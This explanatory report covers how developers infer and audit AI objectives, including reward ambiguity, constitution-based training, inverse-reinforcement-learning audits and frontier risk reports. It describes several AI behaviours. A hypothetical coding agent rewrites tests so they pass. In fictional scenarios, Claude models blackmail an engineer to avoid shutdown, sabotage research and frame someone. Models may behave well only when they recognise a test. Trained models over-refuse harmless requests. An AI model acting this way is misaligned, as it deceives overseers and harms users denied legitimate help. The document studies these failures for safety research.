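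Many rules about actions also depend on the outside world. For example, whether a message is deceptive depends on what its reader will come to believe. An agent that must avoid deception therefore needs a model of its readers, which again raises the difficulty of matching words to parts of a learned model.

### Two objectives that agree in training

Developers cannot directly give a neural network an objective, whatever that objective ranks. They reward behaviour, and different objectives can lead to the same rewarded behaviour.

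Suppose developers train a coding agent by giving it a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. During training, the agent cannot change the tests, and a program passes if and only if it works. A customer later gives the agent access to the folder that contains the tests.

| Action | Chance that the program works | Chance that the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 40% | 40% |
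| Careful repair | 90% | 90% |
| Rewrite the tests (possible only after training) | 0% | 100% |

In training, an agent that values working programs and one that values passing tests will both choose the careful repair. Both earn an average reward of 0.9, so the training algorithm can't use the reward to favour either objective. With access to the folder, the first agent still makes the careful repair, but the second rewrites the tests.

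The developers could add training tasks in which the agent can edit the tests, and penalise it for doing so. That would count against the second objective but not against a third, which favours passing the tests by any method except editing them. An agent with this third objective might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns memorised answers.

The reward is therefore consistent with several objectives. Which one the network acquires depends partly on other factors, such as what it learned from text before this training began. Some developers now try to influence what it learns before then.

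### Training principles instead of a utility function

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, describing the values and character it wants the model to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the document, which is about 20,000 words long, and its use in supervised learning (training on examples) and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document's ideals, in the announcement that Zac and Drake shared in *Claude's new constitution*.

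Readers can often judge whether a particular action fits a description of Claude's values and character. But the description is not a utility function, so nobody can use it to calculate how much of one value Claude should give up for another.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well training of this kind carries over to new situations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. Across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers trained copies of it on different data:

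| Additional training data | Size, in millions of tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, though it had only about one twenty-eighth as much text. Its conversations are very different from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution.

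Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in those audits.

They think the original problem arose because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar setting where it could take actions, the model fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. To change this, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of both, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, improvements from constitution documents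 lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of their results suggest that safety training affects the Claude persona more than the other characters the network can play. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who asked only one of these questions could be misled.

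Other evidence is less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in similar situations. The effects mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason, and they did not extend to more realistic tests. On those tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two companies used different models and documents, which could explain the different results.

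In December 2026, seven months after the work by Kutasov and colleagues, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on principles can therefore carry over to very different situations, but developers cannot assume that it will.

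### Keeping a distribution over possible rewards

If training does not guarantee a particular objective, developers need a way to check which one a system has. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Since many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, it calculates a probability distribution over candidates instead of choosing one.

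The audit compares two versions of a model, a baseline and one trained further to avoid toxic language. A program that scores toxicity supplied the reward for that training. Both versions continue the same prompts by about 20 tokens, and the aim is to recover the reward from the resulting pairs of texts.

The method represents each text o as a list of numbers φ(o), which it takes from the language model. It assumes that the reward R(o) is a weighted sum of these numbers. Every weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero. If o⁺ comes from the trained version and o⁻ from the baseline, the assumed probability of preferring o⁺ is

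P(o⁺ over o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))),

where α is a fixed number. This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options. Weights that make the observed preferences more likely become more probable.

Suppose α is 1, and one candidate rewards politeness while the other rewards brevity. If the trained version's text is one unit politer and one unit shorter, both candidates give it a 73% chance of being preferred, so no number of such pairs can distinguish them. If the text is one unit politer but one unit longer, the politeness candidate gives 73% and the brevity candidate gives 27%. Five pairs of this second kind would make politeness about 148 times as probable as brevity.

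Bou and colleagues process the pairs in five rounds, starting each round from the distribution that the previous one produced. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, the logarithm was −196 with one round and −897 with five.

The distribution's volume shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵², but that change is spread over 2,048 weights, one for each number Llama-3.2-1B uses to represent a text, so a typical weight's standard deviation falls by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same answer whether data arrive in one batch or five, so splitting a fixed set of data cannot add evidence.

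Training a model on the inferred rewards is a stronger test of them. When Bou and colleagues trained the baseline model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, off-topic text that broke off suddenly. The inferred reward and the real one had favoured similar texts in the original data, but they diverged once a model was trained to score highly on the inferred reward. Training on rewards from later rounds avoided this problem and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original toxicity scores.

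The auditors' uncertainty was also higher for texts unlike those in the data. The variance of the reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a measure of how unusual the text was. Much of this correlation follows from the formula, because large feature values increase both quantities. Auditors can use a high variance as a sign that a text is unlike their data, but a low variance does not show that the reward is right.

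Helpfulness was harder to infer than toxicity. The inferred reward identified the preferred text about 73% of the time, and using a model eight times as large barely improved this.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It requires the preferred text in each of these pairs to score higher by at least a set margin, and proves that this reduces the set of possible rewards. However, any reward that already ranks these pairs correctly can meet the margin if all its weights are multiplied by a large enough number, which changes only the unit. For pairs already in the data, the theorem therefore rules out ties and some choices of unit, but no other rankings. The experimental evidence for the method is stronger, since training on its rewards reduced toxicity more than training on rewards from standard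 methods.

### Reconstructing a reward from a change in behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, aim to find out whether a model has learned to exploit flaws in its training reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. They assume that training raised the model's expected reward while penalising it for moving away from the baseline. If the training reached the best possible result, then

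trained probability of y = baseline probability of y × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is a prompt, y is a response, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is therefore β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, plus a number that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose β is 1 and training raises the probability of response A from 10% to 40%, while response B stays at 20%. The reward for A must then exceed the reward for B by ln 4, or about 1.4. Since each prompt has its own unknown number, we cannot tell from behaviour how rewards for different prompts compare.

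Beigi and colleagues estimate the reward by training a separate network to identify the trained model's response among five responses to the same prompt, with the other four coming from the baseline. They treat the score the network gives each response as the reward. They then use a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses a network's activations using a few features from a large set, to split the score into parts people can interpret, such as unnecessary caveats or standard refusals.

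They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B that they had trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

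The researchers find the features behind a known kind of hacking by looking at examples of it for features that contribute unusually large amounts to the reward. In responses that were too long, they found 22 such features. A score based on these features was higher for a random hacked response than for a random normal one 88% of the time. Penalising the features behind excessive caution reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less useful for kinds that nobody has anticipated.

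### What the two methods assume

Both methods narrow down which features of a response increase its reward. To do this, they make assumptions about other sources of ambiguity described in earlier sections.

| Source of ambiguity | Bou and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards fit the data | Estimate how widely they vary | Produce one reward and test it |
| Unknown decision rule | Assume noisy choice with a fixed α | Assume training reached its best possible result |
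| Unknown form of reward | Assume a weighted sum of fixed features | Let a network learn the form |
| Effects of a response on later events | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Another persona or setting | Need new data | Need new data |

Both methods start from the difference between two models, so they can miss any preference the models share. Suppose the baseline recommends its developer's products 80% of the time, and further training leaves this unchanged. The ratio of probabilities is then 1, so the reconstructed reward contains no preference for those products. An auditor who treated that reward as the model's whole objective would miss the bias.

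The experimenters also worked with models of at most about eight billion parameters, and they knew which reward had shaped each model's behaviour because they had supplied it. Developers train a frontier model on many kinds of data and reward, so auditors have no single correct reward to compare with the one they infer. The transfer theorems showed that even a reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly may give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

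### What developers can claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a public case for a frontier model's safety that doesn't depend on knowing its utility function. It argues that various kinds of misalignment are unlikely or would probably do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour everywhere without anyone having noticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

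Testing a model in many ordinary situations gives good evidence against a harmful aim that affects all its behaviour, but much weaker evidence against one that appears only in rare circumstances. Anthropic lists such hidden, context-dependent misalignment among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic concludes that misalignment that appears everywhere is "very unlikely" from four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It treats each as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined conclusion is weaker if all four can miss the same problem. For example, models that behave well only when they recognise a test could pass both the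 current tests and those of earlier models despite being misaligned.

The independent evaluator METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

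Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

On this evidence, developers can report how often a model misbehaves in particular tests and argue that it currently lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. They cannot yet claim to know what it would pursue if it had that ability. The argument about ability also becomes weaker as models become more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from models deployed that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible".

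Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less helpful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activations.

### Reporting an inferred objective

Anyone who publishes an inferred utility or reward function should say how they obtained it, so that readers can judge where it applies. Suppose researchers infer how a hospital's AI assistant ranks patients who need a bed. Their report could include these details:

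| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 2,000 choices between two patients, in both orders, with no neutral option and a new conversation each time | GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose, but not when it could answer "no preference" |
| Persona | The default assistant with the hospital's standard instructions | Gemma's evil persona favoured tasks that its default assistant avoided |
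| Decision rule | Noisy choice, with better options more likely | An observer who assumed that the assistant favoured worse options would reverse its ranking |
| Range of settings | Written cases in English, with no access to the booking system | The costs inferred from models' medical decisions changed when researchers added a probability to the prompt |

The researchers should also say what the function ranks. A function that ranks outcomes for patients' health could predict what the assistant would do with new treatments, but one that ranks only the assistant's answers to a fixed list of questions could not. If other functions fit the choices equally well, the researchers should report where the functions' predictions differ and test those cases next.

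The inferred function might predict 94% of the assistant's choices in new written cases but only 70% when the assistant can book beds itself. If the researchers reported only the first figure, the hospital would trust the booking system too much. They should report accuracy separately for each setting, along with any signs that the assistant recognised it was being tested. If the hospital changes the model or its instructions, the researchers should repeat the measurements before relying on the old function.
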